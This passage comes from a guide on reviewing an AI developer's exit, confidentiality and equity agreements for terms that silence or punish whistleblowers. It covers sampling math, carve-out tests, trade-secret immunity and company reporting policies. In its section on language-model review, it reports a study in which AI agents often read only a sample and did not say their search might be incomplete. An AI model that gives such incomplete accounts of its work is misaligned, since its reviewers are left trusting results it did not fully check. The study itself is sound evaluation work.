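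Templates are the obvious place to start, because one bad sentence in a standard form may bind hundreds of people. But a template shows only what the company meant people to sign. For example, a reviewer who saw only Foot Locker's corrected forms would have missed the old forms that were still in use.

The computer comparison of signed copies described in the previous section narrows this gap. If 520 of the 600 exit agreements match one of seven templates, the reviewer can check the wording of all 520 by reading the seven templates. The comparison could still miss a handwritten change on a scanned page or a side letter in another folder, so someone also has to read some of the signed copies.

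Financial auditors rarely have time to check every invoice, and they have standard terms for the ways a review can go wrong. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), New Zealand's edition of the international standard on audit sampling, defines *sampling risk* as the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a test of the whole population. *Non-sampling risk* covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, such as reading a bad clause without recognizing it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American counterpart from the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, notes that an auditor can test every item and still miss a problem. This could easily happen to someone reading hundreds of nearly identical agreements.

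### How many to sample

A *deviation* is a sampled document that fails a test. The next section gives the tests for confidentiality and nondisparagement clauses. Before drawing the sample, the reviewer chooses a *tolerable rate*, the highest share of failing documents they would accept. The calculation below assumes a tolerable rate of 5 percent and no expected deviations.

If a share p of all the documents fail, a document picked at random passes with probability 1 − p, and n such documents all pass with a probability of about (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants a population with a failure rate of p to produce a clean sample no more than 5 percent of the time:

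(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

The next step is to take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the reviewer needs 59 documents. The PCAOB gives almost the same example, in which an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items can treat the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent as acceptably low.

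| Tolerable rate | Documents to read, all of which must pass | The same rate among 4,000 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 400 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 200 |
| 2 percent | 149 | 80 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 40 |

The formula does not include the population size, which makes little difference unless the population is small. For 600 documents, an exact calculation gives 56 instead of 59.

The formula works only if every document has the same chance of selection. The reviewer should therefore number the full list and have a computer draw the sample at random, without letting the company suggest substitutes. Both auditing standards also allow "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system, but the formula does not apply to samples chosen that way.

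Sometimes the computer will pick a person whose agreement nobody can find. Under both standards, an auditor who cannot test an item, even by another method, ordinarily counts it as a deviation. The international standard allows a replacement only when the test does not apply to the item. The reviewer can therefore replace a former employee who signed no exit agreement, but counts a signed agreement that has disappeared as a deviation. This rule prevents a company from improving its result by losing its worst agreements.

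### What a clean sample leaves open

A clean sample of 59 does not show that every agreement is clean. If 28 of the 600 exit agreements failed, a random sample of 59 would still miss all of them slightly more than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence level means that if 5 percent or more of the agreements failed, at least 95 out of 100 such samples would include one that failed. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that fewer than 5 percent fail.

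A single deviation in 60 means the sample no longer supports the conclusion that the true rate is at most 5 percent, because the same kind of calculation then allows a true rate of up to about 7.7 percent. The PCAOB says that two or more deviations in 60 may mean an unacceptably high risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent, and it leaves a single deviation to the auditor's judgment.

The 5 percent rate is hard to defend for employment agreements. PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less when an auditor wants strong assurance from the sample, and 10 percent or more when other evidence is available. Those figures are for tests of accounting controls, where many deviations do no damage. For example, a payment may be proper even if nobody signed the approval form. But an agreement that forbids an engineer to report a danger already binds that engineer, and 5 percent of 600 is 30 people. PCAOB also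 says that if the consequences of a mistake are too serious to justify any uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything.

### When only six agreements contain the clause

A harmful clause may be very rare. The SEC's case against IDEX, for example, concerned only three agreements.

Say that 6 of the invented developer's 600 exit agreements contain a gag clause, meaning one that forbids the signer to report a danger to anyone outside the company. The reviewer draws 59 at random. The exact chance of missing all six is the number of ways to choose 59 documents from the 594 harmless ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 59 from all 600. In general, for N documents of which K contain the clause, and a sample of n:

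P(miss all K) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An easier way to calculate it is to take the six gagged agreements one at a time. The sample leaves out 541 of the 600 documents, so the first agreement escapes with probability 541/600. If it does, 540 of the other 599 documents are outside the sample, so the next escapes with probability 540/599, and so on:

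541/600 × 540/599 × 539/598 × 538/597 × 537/596 × 536/595 ≈ 0.54

A sample that could support a reassuring statement about the 5 percent rate would therefore miss the gag clause about 54 percent of the time.

| Exit agreements read, out of 600 | Chance of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 59 | 46 percent |
| 100 | 67 percent |
| 150 | 82 percent |
| 235 | 95 percent |
| 300 | 98 percent |

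The reviewer would have to read 235 agreements, 39 percent of the total, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with a gag clause. If only one person had signed such an agreement, the reviewer would have to read 570 for the same chance.

Finding one, though, shows the reviewer what to search for. When several deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period, XRB's standard suggests that the auditor identify every item with that feature and test them all. A reviewer should do this after finding even one gag clause. If it came from the London office in 2022, that means searching all 600 agreements for the same wording and then reading every agreement London issued that year. The company may reply that the clause was a one-off, but the standard accepts that explanation only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has made the auditor highly certain that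 the rest of the population is unaffected.

### Dividing the population

Random sampling is inefficient here because it ignores what the reviewer already knows about where harmful clauses are likely to be. A better plan is to divide the population into groups by risk, which auditors call *stratification*, and to read some groups in full:

- every version of every template, including withdrawn versions that still bind people
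- every bespoke agreement, and all 25 settlements
- every agreement with a member of the safety staff
- every agreement with a senior person who has left
- every agreement with someone who had raised a concern

Safety staff and senior employees who have left are most likely to know about a serious problem, and a company has the strongest motive to silence someone who has already complained. The reviewer can look for these people in personnel complaints, minutes of safety reviews and exit interviews, but should not try to identify anyone who used an anonymous channel. Asking the personnel department for the files of ten known critics would draw attention to them, so it is better to request those files as part of a much longer list.

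At the hypothetical developer, the 80 exit agreements that match no template count as bespoke. Another 30 people in the high-risk groups signed a standard form. The reviewer reads all 110 and samples 59 of the remaining 490, for a total of 169. A purely random sample of 169 would have an 86 percent chance of including at least one of the six gag clauses and would include between one and two on average. If four of the six are among the 110, the reviewer reads all four under the divided plan.

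The reviewer can't use those 110 agreements to estimate how common gag clauses are overall. Four out of 110 is 3.6 percent, which would mean about 22 gag clauses among the 600, when there are only six. The estimate is too high because the reviewer chose those agreements for being likely to contain one. Adding the 59 random picks makes it 4 out of 169, which still gives an estimate of 14. The estimate could instead be too low if senior people's lawyers had struck out a gag clause that everyone else accepted, because the targeted agreements would then be less likely than the rest to contain one.

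XRB's standard therefore allows an auditor to project a sample's result only to the group it came from. PCAOB likewise separates items the auditor examines in full from those subject to sampling. If all 59 randomly selected agreements are clean, the reviewer can report that 4 of the 110 high-risk agreements failed and, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than 22 of the other 490 would fail. A separate conclusion about one office, such as London, would need its own sample of about the same size, unless the office has few enough agreements to read them all.

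Even under the divided plan, the sample of 59 would miss both of the remaining gag clauses about 77 percent of the time.

### Having a language model read everything

A language model can read all 600 exit agreements much faster than a person can. This doesn't fully solve the rare-clause problem, because models sometimes miss clauses, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 41 types of clause, including nondisparagement clauses, in 102 commercial contracts. The four proprietary models wrongly answered that a contract had no relevant clause about 1 to 7 percent of the time. The worst open model, which a company could run on its own computers to protect confidential files, did so 31 percent of the time. A low rate of this error doesn't by itself make a model useful, since Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, never made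 the error but had one of the lowest overall accuracy scores. The two models compared by clause type also scored near zero on some rare types, such as clauses that leave a party's liability unlimited.

Those models are now more than a year old. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested much stronger ones on clauses from the same collection of contracts. Three AI agents, built on GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had to find every clause of four given types. They found 98 to 100 percent of the relevant clauses when searching through 100, but each found only about 91 percent when searching through about 4,150. According to the answer key, 20 to 31 percent of the clauses they returned were wrong, though a later check of a sample of these apparent errors attributed more than half to mistakes in the key.

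The agents could recognize a relevant clause but did not reliably look at every one. Across ten kinds of search in law, medicine and other fields, the two OpenAI agents usually read a small sample, wrote keyword rules and applied them to the rest. On the full collections, they found only about half of what they were looking for. In 184 of 200 runs on half-size collections, they did not say in their final message that the search might be incomplete. The Claude agent usually divided the documents among helper models, found more, and said in 72 of 100 runs that it might have missed something.

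Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple program that had a much weaker model read every document in small batches. It found 81 percent of the relevant documents for $29, while the Claude agent found 82 percent for $317. On the contract clauses, the program found 92 percent for 34 cents. A reviewer should likewise give the model every agreement in turn and record an answer for each, instead of asking an agent to search a folder.

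If the six people signed six different wordings, a model that finds 91 percent of clauses would be very unlikely to miss them all, so it would do much better than a random sample, which has a 46 percent chance of catching at least one of the six. But if all six signed the same unusual sentence, a model that misreads it once will probably misread it every time.

Models may also have more trouble with unusual contracts. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested whether six models could predict a missing term in 119 recent contracts. They were right 98 percent of the time on promissory notes, which follow standard forms, but only 76 percent on employment agreements. Predicting a term is a different task from finding one, but a model that relies on what contracts usually contain might miss the removal of a carve-out. This is another reason for a person to read the bespoke agreements.

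Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can tell an effective carve-out from an ineffective one. A model that searched only for carve-outs would have cleared Foot Locker's agreements, despite their award waiver. The model's instructions should be to find every clause that restricts speech or makes an employee worse off for speaking, and to leave the legal judgment to the reviewer. Auditing rules offer little help so far. The SEC says the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not address matters specific to artificial intelligence.

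### Checking the agreements that the model cleared

The invented developer has 4,600 confidentiality agreements with current and former staff. The reviewer reads the 480 that belong to high-risk groups and gives the other 4,120 to a model, which flags 120 and clears 4,000. The reviewer then has to read all 120 flagged agreements and a random sample of the cleared ones.

If the reviewer reads 300 of the 4,000 cleared agreements and none fails, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of about 1 percent, so up to about 40 of the 4,000 may still fail (an exact calculation gives 38). Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to estimate this limit, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3.

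Even with a limit of 1 percent, the model can still miss most of the bad agreements. If 20 of the 120 flagged agreements are bad and 40 bad ones remain among the cleared, the model has found only a third of them. The reviewer should report both the number of bad agreements found and the number that may remain.

Reading only the employment agreements on which several models disagree is not safe, because all the models can miss the same clause. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search companies' annual reports for numerical limits in their loan terms, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other, stronger models then read 220 of the reports that all four had cleared, and Gun settled the cases on which those two differed. Sixteen of the 220 contained such a limit. Gun estimated that about 5 percent of all the reports cleared by all four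 models contained a limit, and that all four missed about one in eight of the reports that had one.

All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the software that selected passages had left out the relevant one. In eight, the instructions did not cover that kind of term. Two more were limits written as formulas, which were missed because a later step counted only plain numbers. In the last case, all four models found the term, but the sentence ran across a page break, so the software could not match their quotations to the original and discarded them. A fifth model with the same instructions and passages would probably have missed most of these too.

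The person checking cleared agreements should therefore read the whole original document, including its attachments, not just the passages the software selected. They should also sample agreements with attachments separately, because Gun found misses in 11 of 60 cleared reports that had loan documents attached, but in only 5 of 120 without them. At an AI developer, the equivalent attachment might be an equity schedule at the back of an exit agreement.

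If one of the 300 hand-read agreements fails, the limit rises from about 40 to about 60. More importantly, the reviewer has an example of what the model misses. They should find the cause, correct the instructions or the software, and run all 4,120 agreements again. They should then draw a new sample from those the model clears, because rereading the same 300 would show only that the correction works on a known example.

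A reviewer can also plant agreements with known faults among the real ones, using wording from the SEC's orders. If the model flags all of 59 varied examples, the reviewer can use the formula to claim that the model catches at least 95 percent of similar clauses. The test doesn't show how well the model catches kinds of clauses that weren't planted.

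## Testing confidentiality and nondisparagement wording

The reviewer should first mark every sentence in each selected agreement that limits what the employee may disclose, criticize or keep. Clauses other than the one headed "Confidentiality" usually contain such limits too. A return-of-property clause may require her to give back the test log that proves her point, and a cooperation clause may require her to tell the company whenever an investigator contacts her. The reviewer should also check the definitions, because if "Confidential Information" means all nonpublic information, it includes the undisclosed fact that a safety test never took place.

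The reviewer next marks each carve-out and works out which restrictions it lifts. A carve-out that begins "Nothing in this Section" has no effect on a nondisparagement clause in another section. One that begins "Nothing in this Agreement" covers the whole document, but not a separate confidentiality agreement that the employee signed when she joined.

The reviewer can then put seven questions to the carve-out. The wordings in this table are invented.

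| Question | Wording that fails | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which recipients does it cover? | "to a federal agency" | State officials, legislators and the board are missing |
| Which subjects does it cover? | "concerning violations of law" | Many dangerous uses of AI are legal |
| Does she need permission, or have to give notice? | "after informing the Legal Department" | The company learns who is reporting |
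| May she keep an award? | "Employee shall pay any award to the Company" | She takes the risk and earns nothing |
| May she hand over documents? | "Employee may report orally but shall return all Company materials" | The agency gets an allegation without evidence |
| Does it last after employment? | "While employed, Employee may report..." | The restriction outlives the exception |
| Which clause wins in a conflict? | "The confidentiality terms prevail over all others" | The exception has no effect |

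*New policy guidelines for approving settlement agreements in whistleblower cases*, an August 2016 memo from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, includes several of these faults in its list of terms that staff should reject when they review settlements between whistleblowers and employers. OSHA has since archived the memo, so it may no longer be agency policy, but it is still a useful checklist. One term on the list is a statement that the employee knows of no violation by the employer. If an engineer signs that and later reports a violation, the company can use the statement to attack her credibility.

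OSHA objected to broad clauses whose only exception is "except as provided by law", because employees may not understand what they are still allowed to do. The phrase may be legally sufficient, but an employee would have to research whistleblower law to find out what it permits.

Whether employees may copy documents is the hardest question for a company to answer generously. An agency can do little with an unsupported claim that someone altered a test result, but a developer has good reason to stop people from copying model weights. A reasonable compromise is to let employees copy the documents needed to support their concern, but not weights or passwords.

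### One clause in three drafts

A reviewer can easily pass a carve-out that sounds generous, so it helps to run specific disclosures through the wording. Suppose Ruth, the invented safety engineer, wants to make four:

- The company skipped a safety test that it had always run before a launch, and she tells a member of the board.
- A manager falsified the results of a bioweapons evaluation before the company published them, and she tells the California Attorney General.
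- The company has launched a model that gives working instructions for attacking a hospital's computers. No law forbids the launch, and she tells a state legislator.
- She tells a journalist about the same launch.

The invented developer's original clause is a blanket ban:

> Employee shall not, during or after employment, disclose Confidential Information to any person whom the Company has not authorized in writing to receive it, except as required by law.

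After reading about the SEC's cases, its lawyers add a sentence about violations:

> Nothing in this Agreement prohibits Employee from reporting a possible violation of law to any government agency, without notice to the Company, or from keeping any award for doing so.

A repaired draft replaces that sentence with a longer paragraph:

> During and after employment, Employee may disclose information that Employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law, a breach of the Company's safety commitments, or a danger to public health or safety. Employee may disclose it to any director or responsible colleague, any government agency or legislator, any outside safety evaluator working with the Company, and Employee's own lawyer. Employee needs no permission and need not notify the Company. Employee may provide copies of documents reasonably needed to show the concern and may keep any award. Employee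 may also discuss the concern publicly without revealing trade secrets. This paragraph prevails over every other term of this Agreement, any other agreement with the Company, and any Company policy.

The results below follow the literal wording. SB 53 or another law might override some of them.

| Disclosure | Blanket ban | With the sentence on violations | Repaired draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test, to the board | Closed, unless the director has written authorization | Closed, because the board is not an agency | Open |
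| Falsified evaluation, to the California Attorney General | Closed, because no law requires her to report it | Open | Open |
| Lawful but dangerous launch, to a legislator | Closed | Closed, because she is not reporting a violation | Open |
| The same launch, to a journalist | Closed | Closed | Open, except for trade secrets |

The sentence on violations would probably satisfy the SEC, since it requires no notice and lets Ruth keep an award, but it still leaves three of the four disclosures barred. Its wording is ordinary, and a sample notice in Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Trade Secret Statute Requires Important Updates to Contracts and Policies* also covers reports to any governmental authority about "possible violations of law or regulation". Such wording may be enough at a bank, where the most serious misconduct is usually illegal, but not at an AI developer.

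Ruth would be bypassing her manager to give the board information that she had no written authorization to share. Most companies probably wouldn't punish an engineer for talking to their own board, but a few words in the contract authorizing it would remove the doubt.

The repaired draft lets Ruth give internal documents to a legislator's office. This is a harder case because the office may be worse than an agency at protecting technical secrets. A developer could reasonably require her to share trade secrets with a legislator only in confidence. Requiring her to prove the danger first would be less reasonable, since she may be going to the legislator because the company won't investigate.

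The journalist's row depends on the difference between confidential information and a trade secret. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A method for training a model can easily qualify, and a technique that defeats its safeguards might too. The company's launch of a dangerous model is much less likely to qualify. Without this distinction, the company could call everything secret, and the permission to speak publicly would have no effect.

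State law gives Ruth little protection if she talks to the press. California Labor Code's *Section 232.5* (2023) forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing their working conditions, but does not permit staff to disclose trade secrets. It would protect an engineer who told a reporter about exhausting shifts before a launch, but the danger a model poses to hospitals is probably not a working condition.

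The standard used for sampling is stricter than the law. An agreement fails if it blocks any of the first three disclosures, or if it blocks the fourth for facts that contain no trade secret.

### The immunity for trade secrets

A company can sue someone for taking its trade secrets even without a contract. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allowed companies to bring these lawsuits in federal court, but it also gave some whistleblowers immunity. The law firm Troutman notes that the drafters added the immunity late in the legislative process so that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue.

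The immunity is in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. It protects a person from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law if she discloses the secret:

- in confidence
- to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law

She may also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliating after she reported a suspected violation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar safeguards.

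This immunity would cover Ruth's disclosure of the falsified evaluation to the Attorney General, but not what she told the legislator about a lawful launch. A legislator may well be a government official, but Ruth would not be reporting a suspected violation. The immunity would not cover her disclosure to the journalist either. It therefore protects about the same disclosures as the developer's sentence on violations. The repaired draft can protect more because trade secret law punishes disclosure without the owner's consent, and in that draft the company consents in advance.

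The immunity also has gaps when Ruth does report a violation. It applies only to trade secret law, and a National Law Review article concludes that claims such as breach of fiduciary duty apparently fall outside it. The same reasoning probably applies to a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, which rests on contract law, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement on other grounds. An agreement therefore needs a carve-out as well as a notice of the immunity. The statute also does not excuse unlawful access, so the immunity would not protect Ruth from liability for using a colleague's password to get the evaluation. And because of the word "solely", a company could argue that the immunity does not apply if she also hoped for an award or wanted revenge on her manager.

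Employers must give notice of the immunity in every employee contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. This rule applies to contracts signed or updated after May 11, 2016, and it counts contractors and consultants as employees. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover legal fees or *exemplary damages*, an extra sum of up to twice the actual damages for willful misconduct. Suppose a court found that an engineer had willfully taken secrets and caused $200,000 of harm. She could owe $600,000 plus the company's legal fees if her contract included the notice, but she would owe $200,000 if it did not.

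That penalty does not help a whistleblower who has the immunity, because she would owe nothing either way. A missing notice harms her by leaving her unaware that she is immune. A reviewer should therefore treat a missing notice as a failure even if the company has never sued anyone.

An employer can also comply by referring in the contract to a policy document that sets out how to report suspected violations, as long as it has given the employee that document. The reviewer should check that the document exists, that employees received it, and that it explains the immunity, which it may not. OpenAI's current reporting policy, for example, would probably qualify even though its main text never mentions the immunity.

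### Testing a nondisparagement clause

A carve-out for reports to agencies does not help an engineer who wants to criticize her former employer in a talk or an article, so a nondisparagement clause needs further tests.

The reviewer should look first for an end date. A clause without one usually lasts for life, especially if a sentence near the end of the agreement lists it among the terms that "survive termination". A six-month ban while two sides settle a dispute does much less harm than the lifetime bans at OpenAI and Google.

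The next check is whether the clause covers true statements. American law already lets a company sue over false statements that damage its reputation, and truth is a complete defense, so a nondisparagement clause mainly adds a ban on true statements and honest opinions. If a company says it only wants to prevent lies, the reviewer can ask it to exempt true statements and sincerely held opinions. An exception for "truthful testimony" is much narrower, because it may apply only when a court or agency has called the person as a witness.

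If the clause itself is secret, a board member who notices that three safety researchers have left without comment cannot tell whether they had no complaint or had agreed not to voice one. The agreement should at least allow the employee to show it to a lawyer, her family and any government agency, and to tell anyone that it exists.

Some clauses are *mutual*: the company also promises not to criticize the employee. The two promises are often unequal. The employee may be responsible for everything she says, while the company agrees only to instruct a few named executives not to criticize her. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its 2026 survey that it has no nondisparagement clauses except in specific cases where it entered a mutual agreement with a current or former employee. That is a great improvement on 2024. A mutual promise can be fair to both parties, but it also means that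 neither will tell the public what happened. A reviewer at OpenAI would need to know how many such agreements exist and how many of the people who signed them had raised a safety concern.

A fixed penalty per breach can deter employees far more than the threat of an ordinary lawsuit. Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director whom Meta stopped from promoting her book, faces $50,000 for each breach of the nondisparagement agreement she signed on leaving, according to the Future of Life Institute. If she breached it once in each of 20 interviews, she would owe $1 million.

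In the settlements it reviewed, OSHA asked whether such a penalty was clearly out of proportion to the employer's likely loss, whether it exceeded what the employee received under the settlement, and whether someone in the employee's position could pay it. Suppose Ruth's four months of severance came to $100,000 and her agreement set the penalty at $50,000 per breach. Two critical posts would cost her the whole payment, and a third would leave her worse off than if she had refused to sign. The reviewer should also check what counts as one breach, since a single article might appear on several sites.

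### Why a generous policy does not cure a restrictive contract

A company with a restrictive contract may point to its reporting policy, as OpenAI did in 2024. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, is in some respects much better than the invented sentence on violations. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to notify the company first. The outside authorities include Congress, and the policy gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. An "AI Safety Concern" can be any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so staff do not have to identify a broken law.

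Ruth could therefore report the falsified evaluation to the Attorney General under this policy. She could report the lawful launch to Congress and probably to a state legislator, whom the policy does not specifically mention. Where she could report the skipped test is less clear. The policy's examples of where to raise a safety concern include the Compliance team and an anonymous line, and Compliance may pass the concern to a board committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a board member can receive reports, but the published text does not give employees a direct route to one.

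The policy mostly rules out going to journalists, and it lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. An appendix for the European Union explains that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco doesn't get the information about going to the press that her colleague in Dublin does.

In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. This distinction is defensible, but where the line falls depends on the wording of those agreements. If an agreement defines confidential information as everything nonpublic, the policy does not narrow that definition.

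A company can usually change a policy without asking anyone. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) expressly allowed staff to "provide documents or other information" to agencies. The 2026 version omits this wording from its section on outside reporting and lists taking documents outside the company's systems as theft, "unless protected by law". An engineer who wants to give an agency an incriminating test log now has to work out whether the law protects her. The 2024 version also prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version omits that prohibition, although OpenAI says there that it has no access to the data that would reveal who used the anonymous line. The revision added protection on most other points, so these changes may be unintentional, but that would make no difference to someone who had relied on the old wording.

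The policy and the agreements also cover different people. OpenAI's agreements bind former employees. Outside the European appendix, the policy applies to "personnel", which OpenAI defines as its employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to it. That definition probably excludes former employees.

Internal policies can also be hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that they create no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly says they do and does not disclaim those rights in employment contracts. American technology companies commonly include such disclaimers. If OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate, an employee might have to rely on a whistleblower statute, which might not cover her concern.

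AIWI nevertheless calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. One of the remaining gaps AIWI lists is that the policy does not commit to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide these in practice.

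OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally first. That is usually the quickest way to fix a problem, but it can be risky for the person reporting. Figures in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) show that people had first reported internally in 75 percent of successful SEC cases, but in 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation:

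(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The groups probably differ in other ways, so the figure is only a rough guide. The direction is unsurprising, because a company cannot easily retaliate against someone whose report it does not know about. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only to their employer. A contract should therefore let employees report outside the company without first reporting internally.

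### Anthropic's policy and the outside scores

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for managing catastrophic risks. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. AIWI welcomed the company's commitment to monitor and review how well the policy works, and said no other frontier developer had made such a commitment. But it called the document partial because other kinds of misconduct fall under unpublished internal policies.

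Anthropic posted an updated version of the policy on March 24, 2026. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the update adds reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something breaches the plan. If the plan required the test that Ruth's employer skipped, a policy like this would give her a clear place to report the omission. The published policy would not cover a dangerous launch that complied with the plan, so an outsider could not tell how the company would treat a report about one.

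The institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, two of which directly concern contract wording. The table shows three companies' scores on those two points as of July 2026, with each company's own description of its agreements.

| Company | Average for the whole policy | Explicit exception to NDAs and nondisparagement clauses | Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | What the company told the institute about its agreements |
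|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 0 | They contain no clauses that could deter safety disclosures |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | 10 | Their clauses limit only public disclosure (2025 answer) |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 5 | Their confidentiality clauses limit some public disclosure |

Google's scores of 9 and 10 seem inconsistent with the lifetime ban on criticism that the Washington Post reported four months later. The institute seems to have given those scores because it relied on Google's survey answers. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind answered a question that mentioned journalists by choosing the option that its policy fully protects outside disclosures. Five questions later, it answered that its agreements restrict public disclosure (Future of Life Institute). Both answers could be accurate if the policy allowed disclosures that the contracts forbade, in which case an employee who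 trusted the policy could have broken her contract.

Anthropic also chose the full-protection option but scored 0 for disclosure to the media, apparently because the institute graded its published policy and not its survey answer. Its answer about its agreements is also worth checking, because almost any confidentiality clause could deter someone from taking a safety concern to the press. Anthropic either uses unusually narrow clauses or interpreted the question narrowly. A reviewer could find out which in a few minutes by reading the template.

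Changes in the scores are also hard to interpret. Google's average rose from 4.9 in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) to 5.6 in July 2026, although Google had told the institute that nothing had changed. At least part of the increase may therefore come from the grading.

A developer that intends to honor a generous reporting policy can write it into the employment contract. One sentence would cover most of what is needed: "No agreement between Employee and the Company forbids a disclosure that the Company's reporting policy permitted when Employee made it." The words "when Employee made it" protect someone who relied on the policy before the company changed it. The company should send the same sentence to former employees, because their old agreements will not change otherwise.

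## Equity terms that can punish a former employee

Even if a developer fixes every confidentiality and nondisparagement clause in its contracts, it can still have power over critics who hold its shares. Equity documents let the company decide whether a former employee keeps her shares, when she may sell them and sometimes at what price, and it could use any of these powers to punish her.

### How employees of a private company turn equity into cash

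Equity at a private company usually vests over about four years. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Under its standard terms, a quarter of each grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly installments over the next three years. An engineer with a $4 million grant would have left with nothing if OpenAI had fired her after 11 months, but with about $1.08 million if it had fired her after 13.

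A one-year wait before any equity vests gives a new employee a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI shortened its wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company said it wanted new employees to take more risks. The change may also make it easier for employees to report a safety problem they find in their first few months.

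The units that OpenAI's staff held were in a management company, which held matching units in Aestas, which in turn held a stake in the business. Each company in this chain had its own agreement. (OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, so its current staff probably hold equity under newer papers.)

Employees who want to sell shares in a private company mostly have to wait for a tender offer. The company finds a buyer, or buys the shares itself, and announces the price, the deadline, who may sell, and how much each person may sell. If holders offer more shares than the buyer wants, the company's rules determine whose shares the buyer takes. The Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity with Sam Altman as its chief executive, choose the price, timing, buyers, and sellers.

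A company can therefore hurt a former employee without cancelling any of her equity. If it excludes her from every sale, she keeps all her units, and the company can truthfully say that it has never taken back vested equity. But exclusion may feel to her much like a clawback, because she can't use the units to pay a lawyer or buy a house, and they may become worthless before she gets another chance to sell.

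### Seven powers and where to find them

| Power | Where it usually appears | Evidence that the company has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested equity | Holding-company agreement, grant agreement | A fall in someone's vested balance with no matching payment |
| Repurchasing equity at a price the company sets | Holding-company agreement, equity plan | Repurchase notices, payments, and the valuation behind the price |
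| Excluding a holder from a tender offer | Terms of the offer, holding-company agreement | Eligible holders who received no invitation |
| Setting lower sale limits | Terms of the offer | The amount each person asked to sell, compared with the amount sold |
| Refusing to approve a transfer | Bylaws, holding-company agreement | Requests, replies, and the time each reply took |
| Forfeiture "for cause" | Equity plan, grant agreement | Findings of cause, especially any made after the person left |
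| Board discretion | Equity plan | Board minutes and decisions that treat one holder differently |

The equity administrator should have much of this evidence. Its records are useful because the company's managers cannot easily rewrite them.

**Cancellation.** The Aestas agreement also contained the 60-day condition from OpenAI's separation letter. It required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" and exempted only a few of the employee's rights from that release. This helps explain how OpenAI could present a document with a lifelong nondisparagement clause as the required release.

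OpenAI could also remove a member if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. An article that alarmed investors could arguably have met that test. OpenAI then had discretion to reduce her units to zero, backdate the cancellation to the date of her conduct, and demand the return of any payments she had received since. It did not have to consult her first or give her time to fix the problem, although it had to do both before removing a member because of a regulatory burden.

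OpenAI could require anyone who left the company to withdraw as a member. It could then buy them out "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to the units' fair market value.

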